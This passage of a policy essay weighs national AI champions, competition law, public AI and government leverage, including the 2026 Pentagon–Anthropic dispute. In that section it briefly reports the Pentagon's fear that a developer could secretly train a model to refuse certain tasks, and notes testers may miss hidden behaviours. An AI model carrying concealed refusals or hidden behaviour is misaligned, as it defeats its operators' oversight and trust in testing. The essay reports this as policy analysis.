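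These producers were adopting technology that others had already developed. A French mill could install a spinning machine and use it for years, whereas an AI champion that copies today's best model may find its copy outdated within months. The studies therefore provide evidence that a protected follower can learn, but much less evidence about whether it can overtake a leader that is still improving quickly.

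The Chinese shipbuilding programme shows that a country can take the lead in an industry and get little profit from it. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, used data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014 to estimate their costs, then simulated the industry with and without the subsidies. They estimated total support at about $91 billion. The subsidies raised China's share of the world market by over 40%, but 70% of the expansion came at the expense of Japan and South Korea. For every dollar of subsidy, the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders rose by only 18 cents.

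More than two thirds of the money helped new shipyards to enter the industry. This was the most wasteful part of the spending because it attracted small, inefficient yards. The government later drew up a White List of yards that would get priority. Barwick and colleagues found that concentrating support on low-cost firms greatly reduced the waste, but that the list favoured state-owned yards over the most efficient ones.

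China's subsidies would also have been nearly twice as effective at raising the industry's long-term profits if it had given them in a slump instead of during the boom, when expansion was expensive. Governments building AI capacity now are competing for chips and engineers during a record boom. They could buy more with the same money after a crash, although a country that waits may have few engineers left to hire.

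The programme looks better if the benefits to customers are included. Barwick and colleagues roughly calculated that the extra ships lowered freight rates by 6% and raised China's trade by $144 billion a year, against average subsidies of $11.3 billion. They did not estimate how much of that extra trade was a real gain in welfare. Cheap AI could likewise be worth more to the firms that use it than to the firm that makes it. But a country without a champion can get much of that benefit by buying cheap AI from abroad.

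Airbus is the best evidence for national champions. In a simulation that Seabright published with Damien Neven in 1995, European governments were likely to earn a comfortable return on the money they had put into Airbus. Most of that return came from profits that Boeing would otherwise have made, as in Krugman's example, and passengers and airlines gained only modestly.

Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* (2025) attributes Airbus's success mainly to its attention to customers. Roger Béteille, who ran the first aircraft programme, cut the design from 300 seats to 225–250 because Air France and Lufthansa wanted a smaller plane. This allowed him to replace an expensive Rolls-Royce engine with a cheaper American one, and Britain left the project in response. State backing also let Airbus make offers that no ordinary company could afford. In 1977, it won its first American customer, Eastern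 Airlines, by leasing the airline four aircraft for one dollar.

Developing frontier AI resembles designing aircraft in some ways. Seabright describes aircraft design as largely a matter of spending money on a well-defined goal, such as carrying a given number of passengers on as little fuel as possible. Much AI progress has also come from spending more on larger training runs. But aircraft change slowly. The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 and airlines around the world still fly it, so a late entrant had decades to earn back its costs.

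European champions in faster-moving industries did badly. Unidata, a computer consortium of French, German and Dutch companies, collapsed within two years because each member pushed its own technology. Quaero, a Franco-German search engine meant to compete with Google, began in 2005, split along national lines and ended in 2013. A joint European AI champion would run the same risk.

Juhász and colleagues think a government can do well without consistently picking winners, as long as it stops supporting the losers. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans to both Tesla and Solyndra, a solar cell maker that failed. A success as large as Tesla can make up for many failures, but the government kept supporting Solyndra long after it was clear the company would not become viable. To avoid this, officials need clear targets, close monitoring and a plan, made in advance, for withdrawing support.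 For an AI champion, the target should probably be based on its distance from the frontier rather than its improvement since the year before.

### A champion as insurance

Supporters can accept all this and reply that a champion doesn't need to catch up. A country that relies on foreign AI could lose access to it in a war or a trade dispute, or a foreign government could threaten to cut it off to win concessions. Juhász and colleagues count such security concerns as a valid reason for industrial policy, because a company choosing its suppliers has no incentive to consider national security.

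Such insurance can be worth buying even if the champion never makes a profit. Suppose that a year without foreign AI would cost Britain £50 billion, that there is a 2% chance of this happening in any year, and that a domestic model would prevent half of the damage. The model is then worth £500 million a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true probability, but by this reasoning a model some way behind the frontier could be a reasonable purchase. A hospital that had lost its usual AI system, for example, would be better off with one that is a year out of date than with none.

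A national champion protects a country from losing access to foreign AI only if the champion can operate without the foreign supplier. A company that rents its computers from Microsoft offers little protection in a dispute with the US government. A model that runs on chips already in Britain would keep working, but the chips will eventually fail, and their replacements may need an American export licence.

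A government can get much of this protection without a champion. It can keep copies of good open-weight models, maintain enough public compute to run them and employ engineers who can adapt them. A domestic developer is more useful if foreign companies stop releasing such models, because it can train new ones. Judging by DeepSeek's reported figures, a skilled team could train models slightly behind the frontier for far less than the leaders spend.

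The main danger of treating a national champion as insurance is that this can excuse poor performance. If nobody expects the champion to catch up, its failure is hard to see, and ministers may go on paying for it indefinitely. They could guard against this with a yearly drill in which some public services run for a week with every foreign model switched off. If the services stop working, the champion isn't providing the protection the country is paying for.

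## Do national champions weaken competition?

A champion has little reason to improve if nobody expects its rivals to catch up, and it may have even less if a government shields it from them. Opponents expect such firms to become slow, fragile and expensive. Supporters answer that a few American companies already lead AI, so a state-backed firm elsewhere would give customers another choice. Both can be right, because a government can either shelter a company from rivals or help it challenge them.

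### Khan's case against protection

From 2021 to 2025, Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law alongside the Justice Department. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, a speech at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Khan (2024) rejected the idea that America should spare its dominant technology companies from antitrust cases so that they can beat foreign rivals.

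Khan argued that a firm with few competitors protects the sales it already has. A Kodak engineer invented a portable digital camera in the 1970s, but Kodak did not rush it to market, partly because it would have hurt existing sales. Relying on one producer is also risky. In 2021 an explosion destroyed the only North American plant that made black powder, which the military uses in shells and missiles. And a champion still works for its shareholders. She recalled an Exxon chief executive who said he didn't make decisions based on what was good for the United States.

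Her historical evidence is that Washington sued IBM and AT&T while Europe and Japan protected their own champions, which then fell behind. The IBM case is hard to use as evidence because the government dropped it in 1982, after thirteen years. The AT&T case is better evidence. AT&T ran most of the American telephone network, made the equipment for it and owned the research laboratory Bell Labs. In 1982 it agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and the break-up took effect in 1984.

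Economists have compared patenting in the fields that the AT&T break-up affected with patenting in similar fields. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) reports that the two followed much the same trend until 1982. Patenting in the affected fields then grew 19% more, or about 1,000 extra patents a year, and inventors tried a wider range of technical approaches. Companies outside the old Bell System produced the increase, while Bell's successors patented less than before but made no fewer top inventions.

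Defenders of large firms also cite AT&T, whose Bell Labs invented the transistor while AT&T was a monopoly. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal reply that regulators controlled AT&T's prices and required it to serve the public, so its example doesn't support leaving a national champion unregulated.

An earlier, milder settlement in 1956 required AT&T's Bell System to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found a lasting increase in inventions that built on those patents, but only outside telecommunications. Bell still dominated telecommunications, so a newcomer there probably had few customers to sell to, even with free use of the patents. Similarly, if a government made an AI champion publish its models, other firms might build many products on them without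 competing with the champion itself.

Khan later cited DeepSeek as further evidence. According to AlterNet's *'Canary in the coal mine'*, she argued that American giants had put their effort into acquisitions and barriers to entry, and that a foreign company had then challenged them at low cost. But following the leaders in AI costs little even when they are working hard, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that they had become lazy.

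### What happened to Boeing

Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997 and became the only American maker of large airliners. Khan called the deal the clearest example of a deliberate bet on a national champion. She said Boeing then innovated more slowly, lowered its quality and cut its skilled workforce. Boeing also became a target for foreign pressure, since China could make aircraft orders depend on American policy.

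The FTC majority denied that it was creating a national champion, and in its 1997 statement it called the champion argument "almost certainly a delusion." It cleared the merger because McDonnell Douglas had almost no prospect of selling more airliners. Staff had interviewed over forty airlines, and nearly all described a supplier that no longer influenced the market. Commissioner Mary Azcuenaga, who would have pursued the case further, pointed out in a separate statement that the company had won 4% of the industry's orders in 1996 and still had a $7 billion backlog.

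ITIF's *Lina Khan’s Defective Critique of Boeing as “National Champion”* (2024), by Dorothy Robyn, a former economic adviser to President Clinton, makes the more serious objection that Boeing's quality fell while its competition was increasing. Airbus's share of the world market doubled from 16% to a third in the decade before Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, and kept growing afterwards. Robyn accepts that the merger may have harmed Boeing, but by putting McDonnell Douglas's financial managers in charge of a company that engineers had run, rather than by reducing competition.

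The evidence on prices doesn't support Khan either. An and Zhao (2019), in *Dynamic efficiencies of the 1997 Boeing-McDonnell Douglas merger*, found that the merger lowered the prices of medium-sized wide-body aircraft, which they attribute to faster learning by doing in the merged firm. However, a buyer can't tell from a lower price whether the company has become careless.

Boeing had a competitor in Airbus, but its case may show that one competitor is too few. Airbus had years of unfilled orders, so an airline that lost confidence in the Boeing 737 could not switch quickly. A business can usually replace one AI model with another in weeks. An AI champion would therefore face competitive pressure sooner than Boeing did, unless its government kept foreign models out.

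### Supporting one firm or many

*Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) tested the claim beyond aircraft and telephones, using data on all medium and large enterprises in China between 1998 and 2007. It examined the conditions under which subsidies, tax holidays, loans and tariffs raised productivity.

To measure competition they used the Lerner index, the part of a price that exceeds the cost of making one more unit:

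L = (P − C) / P

Here P is the price and C is that cost. A firm that charges 100 for something that costs it 80 has an index of 0.2. Under perfect competition the index is zero, because rivals force the price down to cost.

Government support raised productivity growth when it went to industries where competition was already strong. The effect was larger when officials spread the support across an industry's firms instead of concentrating it, and when they favoured younger and more productive firms.

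In the working-paper version, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues used a model of two firms to explain why. Each firm can enter the same promising industry or avoid the other by choosing a different one. Without a subsidy, they may choose different industries to keep their profits, and then neither has much reason to innovate. A subsidy open to both can draw them into the same industry, where each has to innovate to stay ahead. If only one firm can get the subsidy, the other has more reason to stay out of that industry.

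The Chinese study was observational, so officials may have spread money most widely in industries whose firms were already doing well, although the study's comparisons are meant to allow for such differences. Most of the firms were also manufacturers that could improve a little at a time, whereas a frontier training run is a single huge expense, more than Britain's whole fund could cover.

The finding is therefore most useful for work that many small firms can afford, such as specialised models, data and testing. For larger projects, a selection contest like South Korea's keeps some of the benefit.

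### Siemens, Alstom and European mergers

Governments can also create a champion by letting two competitors merge. France and Germany wanted Alstom to merge with the train business of Siemens, hoping the combined company could match CRRC, China's state-owned train maker and the largest in the world. The European Commission, which decides on large mergers in the EU, blocked the deal in February 2019.

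The Commission was concerned about the railways that buy the equipment. The merger would have removed a strong competitor from several markets for signalling, which keeps trains a safe distance apart, and combined the two largest European suppliers of very-high-speed trains. The Commission did not expect CRRC to replace the lost competition soon, since the company had never sold such a train outside China or bid for a European signalling contract. Siemens and Alstom offered to sell or license some of their technology, but the Commission thought the firms receiving it would have been too dependent on the merged company to compete with it.

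The two governments responded with a manifesto that suggested letting ministers overrule such decisions in some cases. The EU didn't adopt the idea, and later events mostly support the Commission. In 2021 Alstom became much larger by buying the train business of the Canadian company Bombardier. The purchase strained Alstom's finances, but it kept Siemens as a competitor. CRRC did bid for a Bulgarian train order in 2024, then withdrew when the Commission began investigating its subsidies. Acting against a foreign rival's subsidies can protect European firms without leaving their customers with fewer suppliers.

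Merger decisions often raise suspicions of favouritism. The EU let Boeing buy McDonnell Douglas only after Boeing agreed to cancel exclusive contracts with three airlines and license some patents, conditions that helped Airbus. Brookings' *Antitrust Regulation Across National Borders* nevertheless calls it "almost surely wrong" to think that each side was simply protecting its champion, because American and European law differed.

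The EU may become more sympathetic to large firms. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi asked the Commission to give innovation more weight when it judges mergers. The Commission opened a review of its merger guidelines in May 2025, with questions about scale, resilience and investment. It planned to adopt new guidelines in the last quarter of 2026.

Guidelines can change how officials weigh evidence, but the EU's merger regulation will still prohibit mergers that significantly impede effective competition. Two European AI developers might argue that they could afford a frontier training run only by merging. Under the 2004 guidelines, they would have to show that customers would benefit and that they couldn't achieve this benefit without merging. A regulator could reasonably ask why they couldn't share a data centre instead.

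### Can a champion add a competitor?

Airbus is the usual example of a champion that increased competition, but European subsidies may have changed which firm competed with Boeing more than they changed the number of firms. Robyn doubts that Airbus could have entered the market without subsidies. She also describes large aircraft as a "natural duopoly", an industry with room for about two producers, and says that Airbus succeeded at McDonnell Douglas's expense.

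Some American writers defend the leading companies by pointing to high costs. Lexington Institute's *Lina Khan's "National Champions" Canard* argues that only major technology companies can afford to pursue the most advanced technologies, when one chip factory can cost $20 billion. But a company can become large without buying its competitors or suppliers. The FTC sued in 2021 to stop NVIDIA's $40 billion purchase of Arm, a chip designer whose technology NVIDIA's rivals also use, and the companies abandoned the deal. Khan pointed out that both companies did well without merging.

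High costs also limit what a new champion can achieve. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that high fixed costs push the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone most cheaply. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. No monopoly has emerged, but with current levels of support, a British or French company would join the crowded group behind the leaders, where customers already have plenty of choice. It would add more to competition at the frontier, or in a neglected market such as a language that the leading models handle badly.

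A champion may also depend on the companies it is supposed to challenge. In February 2024 the French developer Mistral, which many Europeans saw as their answer to OpenAI, signed a multi-year partnership with Microsoft. Mistral gained computing power from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and began selling its best model there. Microsoft invested €15 million, which would turn into shares at Mistral's next fundraising. This was less than 1% of the company's recent valuation of about €2 billion. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority soon decided that it had no grounds to examine the partnership as a merger.

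The small stake gave Microsoft little control over Mistral, and Mistral gained access to customers it would have struggled to reach alone. The deal increased competition between models by giving Azure users a new alternative to OpenAI's. But it did not increase competition between cloud providers, and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, now earned money from Azure customers whichever of the two companies' models they chose.

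Mistral has since reduced some of this dependence. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 and became its largest shareholder. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, also owns shares, as do several American funds. Mistral has planned its own data centre near Paris, but the plan relies on 18,000 NVIDIA chips. Europe can replace American capital and Azure with its own investors and data centres, but it has no substitute for those chips yet.

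Depending on a larger company can turn out worse than it has for Mistral. Microsoft had also invested in Inflection, an American developer, and in March 2024 it hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff. Inflection survived but was no longer much of a rival. A government that wants its champion to add lasting competition could require it to sell its models through at least two cloud providers and to give notice before licensing its technology to a larger competitor.

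### When rivals need to cooperate

Competition law can also obstruct cooperation that would make AI safer. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. American courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they condemn certain agreements "per se", including those that fix prices or restrict output, and good intentions are no defence. Felstead (2025) worries in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies will avoid useful safety work because they are unsure how a court would treat it.

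A joint pause is the hardest case. Suppose a test finds that one company's model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its competitors might then stop work on similar models until researchers find a safeguard. Felstead considers four ways to arrange such a pause, which he takes from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

| Type of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
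| Voluntary | Each company decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because the companies have no agreement |
| Contract | Companies promise one another to pause if a model fails its tests | High, because a court may see a per se illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each company promises an auditor to pause when any company's model fails | Substantial, though the companies could argue for the rule of reason |
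| Legal requirement | The government orders the pause | None |

Even a promise to help a competitor can create antitrust risk. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But the other project would presumably have to accept the assistance, and Felstead thinks this could turn OpenAI's decision into an agreement to restrict output. Companies would run an even clearer risk if they agreed on a minimum price to fund safety research.

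Joint testing carries less antitrust risk because it doesn't limit what anyone sells. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, though only on models they had already released. The FTC and the Justice Department could make such work easier by explaining what they allow, but in 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. New guidance wouldn't remove all the risk, since state governments and private companies can also bring antitrust cases.

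A single national champion could pause without anyone else's agreement, but a government prepared to create a monopoly for the sake of safety could instead order every developer in the country to pause. Such an order would break no antitrust law and would leave the competitors in place. Neither measure would bind developers abroad.

### Public AI instead of champions

A government can also build its own AI capacity. Sitaraman and Pascal want the United States to have public data centres and models, and to employ many more AI specialists. They think a government able to do its own work would get better prices from contractors, and no company could threaten to withhold an essential service. They are dissatisfied with current programmes such as the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time but relies on private companies to contribute much of it.

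They would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities. American law once stopped railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried, because a railway that owned a mine could overcharge competing mines. A similar rule could separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers. A second rule would make cloud providers serve all customers on equal terms. For a company like Mistral, this could be worth more than a subsidy, since Microsoft could not then charge OpenAI less for the same computers.

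In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood objects to almost all of this. He has worked on supercomputers for the government and in the AI industry, and he considers staffing the biggest obstacle. AI companies pay more than the government can easily justify, and ambitious engineers dislike its slow decisions. He argues that copying the industry's data centres and models would be extremely expensive, and that public computers could stand idle whenever Congress failed to pass a budget. He adds that government laboratories have worked well with private suppliers for decades. He also rejects the comparison with coal, because coal has many uses without a railway but a data centre is useless without chips.

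His last point doesn't defeat the proposed separation, since a cloud company could still buy chips from a chip maker it doesn't own. His objections about money and staff are harder to answer. The US Department of Energy requested $455 million for its main AI initiative, about half the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run, and that money had to cover much more than training.

But a public model can be useful without matching the frontier. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on a public supercomputer. Training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Apertus can't match the best American models, but anyone may inspect it, adapt it or build a business on it, so the Swiss state didn't have to choose a company.

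Public capacity is less helpful for checking the most dangerous models. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to build frontier models of its own for safety research, but Lockwood replies that the models that matter will belong to private companies. Inspectors could not learn how a private model behaves by studying even an excellent public one. They could run the tests on public computers, but they would still need the company to give them access to its model, or a law requiring it to.

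## Does backing AI companies give a government more say over how AI is built?

Backing an AI company gives a government influence if the company needs the help and can't easily get it elsewhere. It gives much less influence over a rich company, and officials may not use their influence to make AI safer. In 2026, for example, the Pentagon used its power as a customer to try to remove limits that Anthropic had placed on the use of its models.

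### Six ways to gain influence

Conditions on government funding work if officials can check whether the company has complied and can take the money back if it hasn't. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 met both requirements. Chip makers that took its grants had to promise not to significantly expand advanced production in China for ten years. Officials could check this because a new factory is hard to hide, and they could reclaim the whole grant if a company broke the promise. Even companies as large as TSMC and Samsung accepted these terms. An AI company's promise to take safety seriously would be hard to check, so a government would do better to require something specific, such as a named test before each release.

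Control over compute can give a government more influence than funding does, because a company may have no other supplier of chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the Emirati state, used to run partly on Chinese equipment. In 2023 it began removing that equipment to protect its access to American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following year. Although G42 was Abu Dhabi's champion, the pressure came from Washington, which controlled the chips. A government that gives its champion money to buy foreign chips may therefore have less influence over it than the government that licenses the chips.

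A government can influence AI companies through purchasing terms if it buys enough to matter and all its departments ask for the same thing. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, letting the military use a model for anything the law allows, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth chose to remove restrictions, though he could have required a safety test in the same way. The public often can't see these contracts. The Intercept, an American news site, had to sue for the records behind Biddle (2026), *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which describes the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

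Testing a model before its release is useful only if officials get the model early enough for the developer to change it, and if the developer has a reason to listen. A government doesn't have to back the developer to get this access. In November 2024, British and American government institutes published joint pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though neither government owned any of Anthropic. The company gave this access voluntarily, but a government that is a customer can insist on testing. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests.

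Governments can also gain expertise by working with AI companies, if the officials who learn something stay in their jobs and ministers listen to them. Hiring experts is often quicker. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, as its chief scientist without needing a national champion. Being a customer does not guarantee that senior officials understand the product. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, but in March 2026 a Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable it in the middle of a military operation. The Pentagon's lawyers later had to retreat from this claim because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

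The final hope for a champion is that it will give its government a stronger voice in international talks. This works only if other governments need something the champion has. France had Mistral when it hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, but it could not persuade the United States, whose companies lead the field, to sign the summit's declaration. Britain also refused, while about sixty countries signed.

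### Who needs whom?

A company will accept a condition only if complying costs less than refusing. Let S be the value of the support to the company, A the value of the best alternative it could get if it refused, and c the cost of complying. The company accepts if:

c < S − A

Britain's largest award of free compute is worth perhaps £2 million. A start-up that could otherwise get £500,000 of free time from a private cloud provider would gain £1.5 million by taking the award, so it would accept any condition that cost less than that. It would probably agree to a £100,000 safety test, but not to delay its only product by six months if that meant running out of money.

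The government must also be willing to withdraw its support. If ministers have told voters that one company will secure the country's future, they cannot easily drop it for failing a test. If the government also owns shares in the company, withdrawing support would lose it money. It can therefore enforce a condition only if it depends on the company less than the company depends on its support.

A start-up may not depend on government support for long. If its models succeed, private investors will offer it money and compute, and the same award will give the government less influence. A government should therefore ask for lasting commitments early. For example, in return for its first free chip-hours, a company could agree to let the AI Security Institute test every frontier model it ever releases.

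The threat of losing a contract worth a few hundred million dollars, however, cannot have much effect on a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, $100 million a year would be 0.2% of the total. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026. That is more than 400 times the agreement's maximum value.

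A government can threaten an AI company with more than the loss of its contract. It can tell its other suppliers to avoid the company, or it can change the law. A law applies to every developer in the country, including those that have never received public money, so ministers don't need to back rich companies before requiring them to run a safety test.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later made a version for national security work, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial model. The agencies could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without human control. The Pentagon accepted these limits at first, and granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance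 after vetting it for 18 months.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

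Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the US government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. His alternative threat, which treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it, was to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the president direct companies to meet national defence needs.

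Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, nevertheless wrote to him on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal.

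### What each side argues

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their officials should decide how the military fights. If a supplier can forbid lawful uses, commanders cannot be sure a system will do what they need. Michael said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called to ask permission, which he took as a demand for a role in operations. He also feared Anthropic might secretly train a future version to refuse certain tasks. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly objects to a crucial supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

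Anthropic replies that it never tried to control particular operations, and that the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety. It accepts that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but objects to a label that could drive away customers who have nothing to do with the military. The company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars.

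The two sides still describe the disagreement differently. In a November television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the dispute was narrower and concerned the two prohibitions Anthropic had kept.

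### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin heard the California case, which also covered Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the Washington case.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
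| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk under that law? | No, because the government had no real basis to expect sabotage | Yes, because Anthropic could manipulate the model, whatever its motives |
| Was the designation a punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from the failed negotiations |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

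Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had denied it a chance to respond before acting. She pointed out that the memorandum justifying the designation said the risk had grown because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, since they were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cybersecurity. But she rejected the company's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and said that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

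In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. The disagreement is partly about wording. The statute in the Washington case covers anyone who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority read this to include a supplier with no malicious purpose.

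Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about where the majority's reading could lead, asking whether a logistics company that refused to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection would also be a supply chain risk.

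The Pentagon's fear about future versions has some basis, because a developer can train a model to refuse tasks, and testers may not find every hidden behaviour. But this is true of any developer. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining objection was that it distrusted the company. Distrust is a reasonable ground for a buyer to change suppliers, but a weaker one for telling other companies what they may buy.

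For now, both rulings stand. The Pentagon can remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies and unrelated businesses can still buy it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

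### How much did the pressure achieve?

The Pentagon got most of what it asked for before it made any threats, because Anthropic had already dropped all but two of its restrictions. Anthropic kept those two despite the threats. It lost its military business but still held the largest share sale on record.

The Pentagon also had leverage. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon still used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, which suggests that it couldn't replace the model overnight. But by September it expected to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), so it needed roughly seven months to replace one of the world's leading models.

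Competition between AI companies gave the Pentagon more power than its contract did. If Anthropic had been America's only frontier developer, the Pentagon would have had to accept Anthropic's limits or force the company to drop them. With several suppliers, it could buy from a company with fewer objections. This makes it hard for any one developer to keep a restriction that a large customer dislikes, even a sensible one.

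In the Pentagon case, the state was less cautious than the company, contrary to what advocates of state influence over AI often assume. That doesn't mean companies should decide how armies use AI, since nobody elected Amodei and another executive might set much worse limits. Congress could settle the question by prohibiting the uses it considers too dangerous, which would exclude them from "all lawful uses" whichever company the Pentagon bought from.

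### What should smaller countries do?

The case for a champion in a smaller country is that a government has the most power over companies based there. Only the US government could threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. If a British company made one of the world's best models, the British government could pass a law about how the company trained it, and foreign governments that wanted the model would have to deal with Britain. To this extent, Britain's hope of influencing the values and safety of AI through its own companies is reasonable.

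But the argument holds only if other countries would find the company hard to replace. A model some way behind the frontier may be a useful fallback at home, but foreign buyers have many alternatives. Its government could set excellent rules for it without affecting the models that most people use. The company might even move abroad to avoid strict rules, so the government would have to weigh every safety condition against the risk of losing its champion.

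A government can influence the leading models directly through a testing body. Britain started what became the AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, a fifth of what it later put into its Sovereign AI fund. When Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, the United States and China both signed the declaration, and leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models. Britain had no independent frontier company, though having Google DeepMind in London helped. The institute can offer companies skilled testers and knowledge of security threats that they may lack, but it cannot stop a release.

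A government has more coercive power when it controls an essential supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Dutch export decisions therefore matter to every country with ambitions in AI. However, the Netherlands adopted this policy under American pressure, so even a country with an indispensable supplier may end up serving a larger ally's aims. A country without such a company also can't create one in time to affect the next generation of AI, because ASML took decades to reach its position.

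Joint purchasing is open to more countries. Public authorities in the European Union spend about 14% of the bloc's GDP on goods and services. If they all refused to buy any model that hadn't passed a certain test, a developer whose model hadn't passed would stand to lose far more than one ministry's contract. The EU bought Covid vaccines jointly, so a small member such as Malta didn't have to bargain alone. AI would be harder to buy jointly, because hospitals and tax offices want different products and some governments would be tempted to make an exception for their own champion.

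For most smaller countries, a good testing body and joint purchasing together look like a better choice than a national champion. The testers could find a model's faults, and the buyers could refuse the model until the developer fixed them. Neither requires the country to catch up with America first. A champion would help most where a country already has an unusual strength, as the Netherlands does in chip-making machines.

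### How to tell whether a condition worked

A company might agree to a safety condition that only requires work it would have done anyway, so officials would need a record of its earlier plans to judge whether the condition changed anything. Suppose a start-up had scheduled a release for March, and a required test then found that the model gave useful help with making a pathogen. If the company delayed the release until it had fixed the problem, and a second test confirmed the fix, the condition very probably made a difference. A published policy or a new safety team would be much weaker evidence, since either can exist without affecting any release.

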